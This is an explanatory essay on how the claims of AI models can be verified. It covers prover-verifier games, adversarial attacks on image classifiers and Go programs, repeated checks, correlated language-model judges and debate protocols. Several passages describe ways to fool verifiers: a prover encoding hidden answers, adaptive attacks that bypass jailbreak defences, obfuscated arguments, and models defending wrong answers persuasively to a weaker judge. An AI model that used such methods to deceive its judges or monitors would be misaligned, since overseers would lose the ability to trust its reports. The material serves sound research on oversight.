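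Training with Morgana can stop Merlin from passing Arthur the answer in code. In one experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues trained the system on census records to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for showing the "sex" entry. Without Morgana, Merlin learned to send the education entry for men and the working-hours entry for women. With Morgana, Arthur could not safely rely on this code, because she could swap the two entries to mislead him. Merlin then revealed "sex" or, when the penalty was heavier, Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%.

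Wäldchen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how informative Merlin's chosen parts are. It depends on α, Morgana's success rate divided by Merlin's on images where she could in principle use one of his parts. Suppose Arthur fails with Merlin on 1% of images and Morgana fools him on 1%, and set the bound's other constants to 1. If Morgana is as capable as Merlin (α = 1), a part that Merlin chooses indicates the right class at least 98% of the time. With measured soundness still at 99%, the bound falls to about 90% at α = 0.1 and to 49% at α = 0.01, which is below the 50% that guessing achieves with two equally common classes.

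For small problems, a computer can find Morgana's best selection by trying them all. If each record has 14 entries and she must choose seven, there are 3,432 possible selections. The result is a true worst case over provers, though still an average over records. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) works at a scale where this is impossible. It converts each image into scores for a list of concepts, and each prover shows Arthur 32 of them. Even with 1,000 concepts on the list, there would be about 10⁶⁰ possible selections.

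On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Turan and colleagues' system classified 83.3% of images correctly and had a soundness of 99.99%. An earlier version that worked with pixels scored 15.3% and 96.3%. The gain in accuracy is impressive, but the 99.99% is the rate at which one trained Morgana failed. It would have been higher with a weaker Morgana, or with an Arthur who always answered "don't know". Turan and colleagues say that α can't in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theorem as motivation for their method, not as something their experiments measure.

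### Image classifiers

Adversarial training and its alternatives have been studied longest in image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find one by computing the *gradient*, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, and taking many small steps in that direction.

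Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading conference, all claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven of them made the gradient hard for an attacker to use, for example by adding random noise or a processing step with no useful gradient. The standard attack follows the gradient, so it failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues replaced the processing step with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the noise, and accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of the seven defences.

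One of the other two defences was plain adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on new adversarial examples at each step. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, held at 47% when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8 parts in 256. An undefended network that Athalye and colleagues trained got 95% on unaltered images. So adversarial training gave real protection but still failed on more than half the attacked images.

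Researchers learned from this, and by 2020 developers tested nearly all new defences against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for the specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen such defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most turned out to add no robustness at all. The attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking how it should change, though no single attack would have broken all thirteen.

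Checklists haven't solved this either. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a broken gradient, such as a random search finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the five signs don't cover every case. The same pattern has since appeared in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes stronger adaptive attacks that bypass defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model reads.

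### Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this by hand and beat several superhuman programs. These attacks worked even though Go should be an easier case, since the rules limit an attacker to legal moves, the program trains by playing against an opponent, and the best programs are far stronger than any person.

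KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. They then trained that adversary further, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence, and its win rate went from 0% back up to 92% with only a slight change in strategy. Another adversary learned a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

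Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of adversarial training, alternating between a new attacker and a new defence. The final program could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of its games against it. The program was examining 512 positions per move in those games, and it is already superhuman at 64. The adversary used another version of the ring attack, which human players would find no harder to defend against than the earlier ones. Using a different type of neural network didn't help either.

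The defences did make attacks harder. The strongest attacker from the nine rounds won only 42% of its games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. But an attacker won 56% of its games at the same setting against the newest KataGo network in the study, from May 2024, even though no human can match the program in ordinary play.

In rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the nine, the defences also looked better than they were because the attackers did poorly. Tseng and colleagues later tried the final attacker on those same versions of the program, and it beat them all, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck. Anyone who had stopped after round 8 would have thought the program was robust.

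### A certificate for small changes

There is a way to prove robustness for image classifiers without trusting any attack. In *randomized smoothing*, the user adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. Suppose the winning class gets a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then the answer stays the same for every change to the image whose length is less than

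R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The bound holds because shifting the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. For a given p, the classifier most sensitive to a shift divides the images with a flat boundary. Even then, a shift of length 0.5 lowers the winning share from 90% to 61%, so the answer doesn't change. The proof assumes nothing about how the underlying classifier works or how much computing power the attacker has. The user has to estimate p from a sample, but the uncertainty comes from the user's own random noise, just as the uncertainty in an interactive proof comes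 from the verifier's own coins.

The guarantee covers very small changes. A typical image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly, alters each number by 0.0016, which is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The certificate also shows only that the answer is constant in this region, so if the classifier is wrong about the original image, it is provably wrong about every other image in the region.

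Certified robustness works because the permitted changes all lie within a fixed distance of a known input and should all get the same answer. The arguments for a false claim don't form such a set. Two arguments for the same false theorem may have no sentence in common, so a certificate around one gives no guarantee about the other. Even a small edit can change the correct verdict, since deleting the word "not" can make a valid step invalid. Developers can certify a verifier against a narrow list of edits, such as swapping words for synonyms, but a prover isn't restricted to that list.

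Sum-check also has to cover a huge set of possible lies, but the limit on how often two different polynomials can agree applies to all of them. Nobody knows a comparable fact about bad arguments in ordinary prose.

### What failed attacks can show

A defender of adversarial training might reply that a verifier doesn't need a theorem, because repeated failures by many strong and varied attackers are evidence that it is hard to fool, as they are for hash functions. Kirchner and colleagues add that a verifier needs to withstand only the provers that people will actually use, such as models of a certain size and architecture. Both points are reasonable. Plain adversarial training survived the attacks that broke rival defenses in 2018, and those results alone were good reason to prefer it.

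Evidence of a verifier's robustness must come from attackers who start after the verifier is frozen and who know how it works, because attacks left over from training or borrowed from other systems have predicted robustness poorly. The attackers also need to show that their methods can succeed. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues suggest removing the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. Every classifier should then fail completely, and if one doesn't, the attack is broken. For a learned verifier, an evaluator could plant a known weakness and see whether the attackers find it.

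How quickly attacks become harder as the defence is strengthened is more informative than whether one attack failed. Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. When the Go program in the nine-round experiment examined four times as many positions per move, a successful attack took slightly more than four times the compute, mostly because the practice games took more compute to play. The compute needed for attack and defence therefore grew by about the same factor. Evidence like that in cryptography would show the compute needed for attack growing much faster than the compute needed for defence, over a wide enough range that a stronger prover next year wouldn't close the gap.

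The number of attempts matters too. If 30 independent teams fail to fool a verifier, we can be 95% confident that another team of the same kind would succeed less than about 10% of the time. That could be good enough for a verifier that grades homework, but not for one that many provers will attack over several years, since a prover that succeeds once can share its method with the others. The result is also weak evidence about provers with better tools, the kind that training is meant to produce.

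## Does repeating the check make errors vanish?

Repeating the random check on the conference schedule 300 times cut the risk of missing a conflict from 97.5% to about 0.05%. People who use language models as judges often hope for a similar drop when they ask one judge several times, or ask several judges. The size of the drop depends on how likely a false claim is to pass the next check after passing the earlier ones.

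### Freivalds' test

Multiplying two tables of numbers, or *matrices*, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications by the school method. Suppose an untrusted server returns a matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this claim without redoing the work. The verifier picks a column r of random zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with Cr. Each of the three products multiplies a matrix by a single column, so one run takes about three million multiplications.

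If C is right, A(Br) and Cr always agree. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns a C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the verifier gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, so it rejects. With r = (1, 0), it gets (19, 43) both ways and accepts the wrong C. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

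No wrong matrix has a higher chance of passing than this. Suppose C has an error in row i and column j. The two answers then differ in row i by a sum that includes the error times the random bit r_j. If the verifier tosses the coin for r_j last, the other coins have already fixed the rest of the sum, and at most one of the two values of r_j can make the total zero. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2, even if only one entry in a million is wrong or somebody designed C to defeat the test.

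Twenty runs reduce the error to at most 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million, and take only 60 million multiplications. Choosing the random numbers from a larger range reduces the number of runs needed. According to the lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525*, the error per run falls to 1/d if the arithmetic is modulo a prime d and the verifier picks numbers from 0 to d − 1. With d = 101, three runs bring the error below one in a million.

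### Why the bounds multiply

The chance that a false claim passes k checks is always

Pr[ passes check 1 ] × Pr[ passes check 2, given that it passed check 1 ] × … ,

with one factor for each check. In Freivalds' test every factor is at most 1/2, because the verifier tosses new coins for each run and the earlier runs reveal nothing about them.

The same reasoning covers *sequential repetition* of an interactive proof, in which each run starts after the last one ends. The prover can learn from each run and change its behaviour in the next, but the soundness condition still limits it because that condition applies to every prover. Sequential repetition also works for arguments, where soundness covers only provers with limited computing power, because a few more runs don't remove that limit.

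A low average error doesn't give such a bound on each factor. For example, the verifier described earlier always accepts claim 100 and always rejects the other 99 false claims. A random false claim passes its first check with probability 1%. Any claim that passes must be claim 100, so it also passes every later check, and a thousand repetitions leave the false acceptance rate at 1%.

### Running the copies at the same time

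Sequential repetition can be slow. A protocol of 100 rounds takes 2,000 rounds if the verifier repeats it 20 times. In *parallel repetition*, the verifier runs all 20 copies at once, so they take only 100 rounds. But the prover sees the questions from every copy before it answers any, and might use one copy to help with another.

In an interactive proof with a single prover, the prover gains nothing by coordinating its answers across parallel copies. At the last step, the verifier's coins in the different copies are independent, so the chance of passing all of them is the product of the separate chances. The prover maximizes this product by maximizing each factor, which means playing each copy as if the others didn't exist. The same argument applies to each earlier step, working back from the last message to the first. The error of 20 parallel copies is therefore the error of one copy raised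 to the 20th power.

The argument fails if the verifier questions two provers who can't talk to each other. Uriel Feige found a simple game that shows why. The verifier sends the provers, Alice and Bob, one random bit each. Each replies with a player's name and a bit, and they win if their replies are identical and the named player received that bit. Whichever player they name, the other has to guess that player's bit, so they win at most half the time.

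They can also win two simultaneous copies half the time. Both name Alice in copy 1 and Bob in copy 2. Alice replies in both copies with the bit she received in copy 1, and Bob replies in both with the bit he received in copy 2. They win both copies if those two bits are equal. Playing twenty copies in pairs this way gives them a chance of at least 1 in 1,024, compared with about one in a million if the chances for single copies multiplied. Ran Raz proved in 1995 that in any two-prover game the provers can't win with certainty, the chance of winning every copy still falls exponentially as copies are added, but it can fall much more slowly than multiplication would give.

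Arguments can fail in a similar way. *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* (Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, 1997) gives four-round protocols whose error doesn't fall at all. *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* (Haitner, 2009) explains the idea with safes, which stand for cryptographic commitments. The verifier sends the prover a locked safe containing a random bit, and the prover sends back a safe containing a bit of its own. Then both open their safes. The verifier accepts if the bits match and the prover didn't simply return the verifier's own safe. A prover that can't see into the verifier's safe wins half the time.

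With two copies, the prover sends each verifier a copy of the other verifier's safe. When the verifiers open their safes, the prover learns how to open the ones it sent. It passes both checks whenever the two verifiers chose the same bit, which is again half the time. Sequential repetition prevents this trick because the second verifier's safe doesn't exist until the first run is over. Pietrzak and Wikström, in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, built a single protocol whose error stays above a constant no matter how many copies the verifier runs in parallel.

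These are specially designed protocols, and designers know several ways to avoid the problem. Bellare and colleagues proved that parallel repetition works for arguments with at most three rounds. Håstad, Pass and colleagues, in *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem*, proved it for arguments in which the verifier sends only random coins, as it does in sum-check. For any other argument, Haitner suggests changing the verifier so that in each round, with a small probability, it stops and accepts. This makes the verifier slightly worse, but the prover in the safes example can no longer count on one verifier to open the safe it needs for the other.

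### Asking one judge again

A language-model judge's output is usually partly random, so the judge may accept an argument on one run and reject it on the next. Let p be the chance that it accepts a particular false argument. Freivalds' test accepts any wrong matrix product with probability at most 1/2, but p has no guaranteed limit below 1. It may be 0.3 for one argument and 1 for another.

If a judge accepts an argument for a false claim with probability 0.3, taking the majority of nine verdicts lowers that probability to about 0.1, but if it starts at 0.7, the majority raises it to about 0.9. Requiring all nine verdicts to accept lowers 0.7 to 0.04, but it also rejects more true claims and doesn't help when the judge always accepts the argument. Resampling therefore removes errors caused by the judge's own randomness, but not those caused by the argument. A deterministic judge gives the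 same verdict every time, so repeating its check has no effect.

Errors can remain even when a model repeatedly gives the same answer. Sedoc and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond eight times. All eight answers agreed on 142 questions, and 12 of those unanimous answers were wrong. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned Sonnet about its reasoning, the procedure accepted only 4 of the 12 wrong answers, but it also withheld 27 of the 130 right ones.

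### Several judges that share mistakes

Using different judges should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose that 5% of false claims fool every judge, and that each judge independently accepts any other false claim 10% of the time. One judge then accepts 5% + 0.95 × 10% = 14.5% of false claims. Nine judges would all accept about 5% of false claims, but a user who assumed their errors were independent would expect them all to accept only about 3 in 100 million.

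| Judges, all of whom accept | False claims accepted | Prediction if errors were independent | Chance that the next judge also accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 41% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 2.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% | 98% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 0.000003% | nearly 100% |

Each acceptance makes it more likely that the claim is one of those that fool every judge, so the next acceptance is weaker evidence. In Freivalds' test, the last column would stay at 50% or less however many times the check was repeated. These figures also assume that false claims are picked at random. A prover that can find the 5% that fool every judge will be accepted however many judges there are.

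Kohli (2026) measured this effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated how strongly their errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges are always wrong together. The average correlation was 0.391.

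Statisticians convert such a figure into an *effective number* of judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the average of their votes is as noisy as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. They gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. On another set of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

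Part of the correlation may come from the reference answers. People disagree about many of these sentences, so judges that share a reasonable minority reading count as sharing an error. This can't explain all of it, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, it was 1.99.

In September, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) reported a similar study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which judges picked the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation was 0.206, which made the panel equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91–93%. But their correlation on the same kind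 of task was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

Both studies tried to make the judges' errors less alike.

| Change | Study | Effective number before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | Kohli | 2.18 → 2.17 |
| List the possible answers in reverse order | Kohli | 2.18 → 2.15 |
| Have judges reason before giving a verdict | Kohli | 2.18 → 1.94 |
| Keep only the best judge from each of the seven families | Kohli | 2.18 → 1.93 |
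| Briefly fine-tune three small models | Hossain and colleagues | 3.21 → 3.40 |
| Add five small open models to six leading ones | Hossain and colleagues | 1.88 → 3.83 |

Using models from different companies did little to help. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that a second copy of a model, trained with a different random seed, added only 0.11 to the effective number. When Kohli weighted the votes by each judge's accuracy, which requires an answer key, the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

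Mixing strong and weak models was the only change that raised the effective number much, and it also made the verdicts slightly more accurate. By majority vote, the six leading models were right on 90.0% of the pairs, the mixed panel of eleven on 91.5%, and a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 93.3%. But on a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate of the three, with 71.3%.

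The effective number describes how noisy an average of votes is, but it poorly predicts how often a unanimous panel is wrong. In the 5% example, the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.31, so nine judges have an effective number of about 2.6. With 2.6 independent judges, all would accept a false claim about 0.7% of the time. The nine judges all do so 5% of the time because their shared errors are concentrated in a few claims.

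The correlation can fall even as verdicts get worse. Hossain and colleagues simulated a panel in which one group of judges tended to favour an answer because of its position on the page. They switched the correct answer on up to 20% of 2,000 pairs, choosing pairs where these judges had mostly backed the answer that became wrong. The majority was then wrong on nearly all of the changed pairs, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. This probably happened because the biased judges were wrong on pairs that the others got right, which partly cancelled the correlation inside each group.

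Developers should therefore measure how correlated the judges are and use trusted labels to measure how often their unanimous verdicts are wrong. Even then, the measured error rate covers only the sampled claims, and a prover may find other false claims that every judge wrongly accepts, just as two proof checkers with unrelated bugs both accepted Kumar's false disproof.

### Adding up evidence without independence

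The checks in a conversation are rarely independent, because the verifier chooses its next question based on earlier answers and the prover adjusts too. Zhang and colleagues prove that a verifier can still accumulate evidence from dependent checks, provided that each check has its own bound.

Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, a false claim passes the next check with probability at most q. The verifier keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the verifier divides the score by that check's q, and if the claim fails once, the verifier rejects it. The verifier accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the target is 20. Freivalds' test has q = 1/2, so each pass doubles the score, and the verifier accepts after five passes, when the score reaches 32.

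The proof treats the score like a gambler's money. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/q with probability at most q and otherwise drops it to zero, so the score doesn't grow on average, whatever the prover did earlier. The verifier stops when the score reaches 20, when it drops to zero or when time runs out. Since the score starts at 1, its average at the end is at most 1, so the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The checks need not be independent, and the q of each check may depend on the conversation so far.

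Zhang and colleagues designed this for people, who sometimes carry out a check wrongly. If the person performs it correctly with probability at least c, the per-check bound q rises to 1 − c(1 − q). For a schedule with 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the bound is 99.1%, and reaching a score of 20 takes more than 300 passes, which is probably more than the organiser would have the patience to run.

The organiser can also follow up suspicious answers without losing the guarantee, as long as some checks remain random. Suppose they toss a coin each round to decide whether to check a random requirement or ask a question of their choice. Even if their own questions never find anything, a false claim about a 40-requirement schedule fails each round with probability at least 1/80. With perfect checking, they would need 239 passes to reach a score of 20, compared with 119 if every check were random.

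Longer reviews reject more true claims, because each round is another chance for the honest prover to give a poor answer or for the person to make a mistake. If each round goes well with probability 99%, all 119 go well only 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare one large check with several small ones. In their illustration, a person multiplies two matrices by hand or runs Freivalds' test five times with the same total effort. The probability of accepting a false claim is at most 6.2% for the multiplication, because the person might make a mistake, and at most 3.3% for the five tests. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least 93.8% for the multiplication and 91.1% for the tests. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and halving the assumed difficulty of the multiplication lowers its limit on false acceptance to 3.4%.

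A panel of judges can't use this rule unless somebody proves, for each judge, a q that holds after every history. The 14.5% in the earlier example doesn't qualify because it is an average over false claims. For the 5% of false claims that every judge accepts, the true q is 1. Dividing the score by 1 leaves it unchanged, so nine acceptances add no evidence.

### What happened when models questioned models

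When the verifier is a language model, nobody has a bound on q, only measurements. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend one wrong answer to each GPQA question against Claude Haiku 4.5 for up to twelve rounds, and Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers. When they also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, though a difference of this size could easily be chance.

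Sedoc and colleagues assume an honest prover that defends what it believes to be the best answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover, they replaced a small verifier with the much stronger GPT-5.5 Pro and allowed up to six attempts at each question. The average number of questioning rounds rose from 1.9 to 14.3. The share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 57% to 75%, and 97.3% of the accepted answers were right in both cases. The extra questioning made the procedure more useful by increasing the number of accepted answers, but it did not make those answers more accurate.

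On Humanity's Last Exam, the outcome depended heavily on the verifier. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on 513 questions, 59.0% of the answers it accepted without revision were right, 27.9 percentage points more than among the rest. Acceptance was a useful signal, but two in five accepted answers were still wrong. When Haiku questioned Sonnet on the same questions, accepted answers were right 7.1 points less often than the rest, though that difference is just within the margin of error.

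Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. It accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers (32%) but only 24 of the 96 right ones (25%). Of the answers Haiku accepted, 15% were right, compared with 19% of all Sonnet's answers before the questioning. If more verifiers with the same blind spots also accepted an answer, a user would have even less reason to believe it.

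## Can questions of human judgement have worst-case guarantees?

Nobody can write an exact specification of a fair contract, so the claim "this contract is fair" has no agreed language L for a soundness theorem to refer to. Theorists avoid this problem by defining truth through a procedure that consults people. Suppose a contract has 300 clauses, and the procedure asks a particular lawyer about each one and accepts the contract if she objects to none. "This contract is acceptable" then means that the full procedure would accept it, which is either true or false even if nobody runs the procedure. The client wants to know which, but can afford only a few of the 300 opinions.

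Formally, the procedure is a program M that can ask an oracle O yes-or-no questions. L is the set of claims x for which M outputs 1 using O's answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan to collect the published studies, discard any with a clear methodological flaw and run a particular statistical analysis on the rest. A computer can do the statistics, but the oracle has to judge whether a study has a clear flaw.

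### Why the standard proof fails

A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates the polynomial g at a random point such as (2, 3, 6), which it can do because it has a formula for g. A lawyer's opinions have no such formula, and she can give them only on actual clauses, which correspond to inputs made of 0s and 1s, not on a point partway between clause 12 and clause 13.

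A different proof wouldn't help, because Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that the theorem is false for a random oracle. The contract example shows why. Suppose a verifier asks the lawyer at most k questions and, when the prover is honest and she approves all 300 clauses, accepts with probability at least 2/3. In that case, there must be some clause the verifier asks about with probability at most k/300. Now suppose she objects to that clause and no other. A dishonest prover can send the messages an honest prover would have sent if she approved everything. The verifier sees no difference unless it asks about the bad clause, so it accepts with probability at least 2/3 − k/300. To get this down to 1/3, it must ask at least 100 questions, and this minimum grows in proportion to the length of the contract.

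Extra rounds of conversation don't change this calculation, and neither does limiting the dishonest prover's computing power, since its task is no harder than the honest prover's. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved a much more general result for random oracles in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. For every time limit t, some computations of t steps have no proof system in which the verifier makes only a vanishing fraction of t queries, even if the proof is interactive and only has to be sound against provers that make a limited number of queries.

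### Two provers who disagree

The client's problem becomes easy if a second prover wants the contract rejected. Call the first prover Alice and the second Bob. Bob says that clause 212 is the bad one, the verifier asks the lawyer about clause 212, and her answer settles the matter. One question is enough, however long the contract is. This method is called *debate*. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

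Debate also works when no single item refutes the claim. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If she correctly says that 95 are below 500, she has to claim 74 for the upper half, which really has 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The verifier only has to check the additions and whether that number is prime. For all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 100 rounds would be enough.

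This protocol doesn't require a formula for primes. The last check could instead be a question to a person, so the result relativizes. More generally, Alice can state what a computer's memory would contain halfway through a computation, and Bob can choose the half that contains a mistake. Irving and colleagues use games of this kind to show that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, and Chen and colleagues note that this still holds with an oracle.

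The guarantee is weaker than soundness against every prover, though, because it requires the prover arguing for the truth to play well. If the claim is false and Bob plays well, the verifier rejects it whatever Alice does. If the claim is true, the verifier accepts it under the same condition with the roles reversed. If Bob overlooks clause 212, or if he and Alice both want the client to sign, the verifier accepts a bad contract.

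Irving and colleagues hope that competition will produce a competent truth-teller. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues doubt that two AI models will have equal abilities or that one of them will be truthful. Two copies of one model would have equal abilities, but they would probably share blind spots.

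In the set-up that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, human raters answer the verifier's questions only during training. After that, users trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't point out a flaw, so they would be relying on Bob, a learned verifier.

### When the honest debater has limited time

The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. A real Alice could not count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, and a real Bob could not tell which half of her count was wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater must win with roughly the effort of carrying out the computation once. The dishonest debater has no such limit, as in doubly-efficient interactive proofs.

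In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole computation, including her prediction of every human answer. Bob names a step that he says is wrong. The verifier checks only that step, which takes at most a fixed number of questions to a person, however long the computation is. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work.

The guarantee requires Alice to write out the argument in full, in steps that a person could judge, whereas the original form of debate could handle arguments far too long to write down. Both debaters must also predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

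People also give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a version for random answers. Alice might say that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to three quarters. Small misstatements can add up over a long computation, so the number of questions grows with K², where K is the largest factor by which a small change in the raters' probabilities can change the probability of the final verdict.

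For the contract, K is about 300. If the lawyer's chance of approving each clause fell from 100% to 99.9%, her chance of approving all 300 would fall to 74%. K² is 90,000, so the protocol saves nothing over asking about every clause. The protocol is more useful when the conclusion depends only slightly on each answer, but the constant number of questions can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A tighter proof would probably reduce that number substantially.

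### Obfuscated arguments

To avoid writing out a huge argument, Alice could give only an outline and fill in the parts that Bob challenges. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest Alice can exploit this.

Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, so he knows that one of Alice's claims is false. But to say which one, he would have to find a factor, and widely used encryption depends on that being hard. If he guesses, he will almost certainly pick an interval without a factor, and Alice will win without knowing where the flaw is herself.

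In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, Bob loses the debate even though he is honest, as capable as Alice, and right that her argument is wrong. Barnes found that such arguments arose in experiments without anybody setting out to construct them. An honest debater with realistic computing power is therefore not enough for this kind of debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the false part of Alice's claim. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true and how the parts depend on each other. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then divides that part, and Bob gives probabilities for the new pieces. If these imply a different probability for the part than Bob gave before, Alice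 gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses if she predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, a human answer replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten intervals contains a factor and neither player can tell which. Bob says that each interval has a 90% chance of containing no factor and that exactly one contains a factor, which implies that x is not prime. Alice has to pick an interval and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She will probably pick one without a factor, where his estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error is about 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing, and Bob avoids losing even though he hasn't found the factor.

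The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice who can answer every question in the debate, and whose argument is *stable*, earns at least a certain reward against any Bob. It also guarantees that for every Alice there is a Bob, not too much larger than she is, who keeps her average reward below a limit that depends on how often her answers are right. Developers could therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

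An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the studies do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the argument has ρ = 4. To call the claim certainly false, Bob must give the 40 studies an average chance of at least a quarter of being wrong, and Alice can gain from such a large error.

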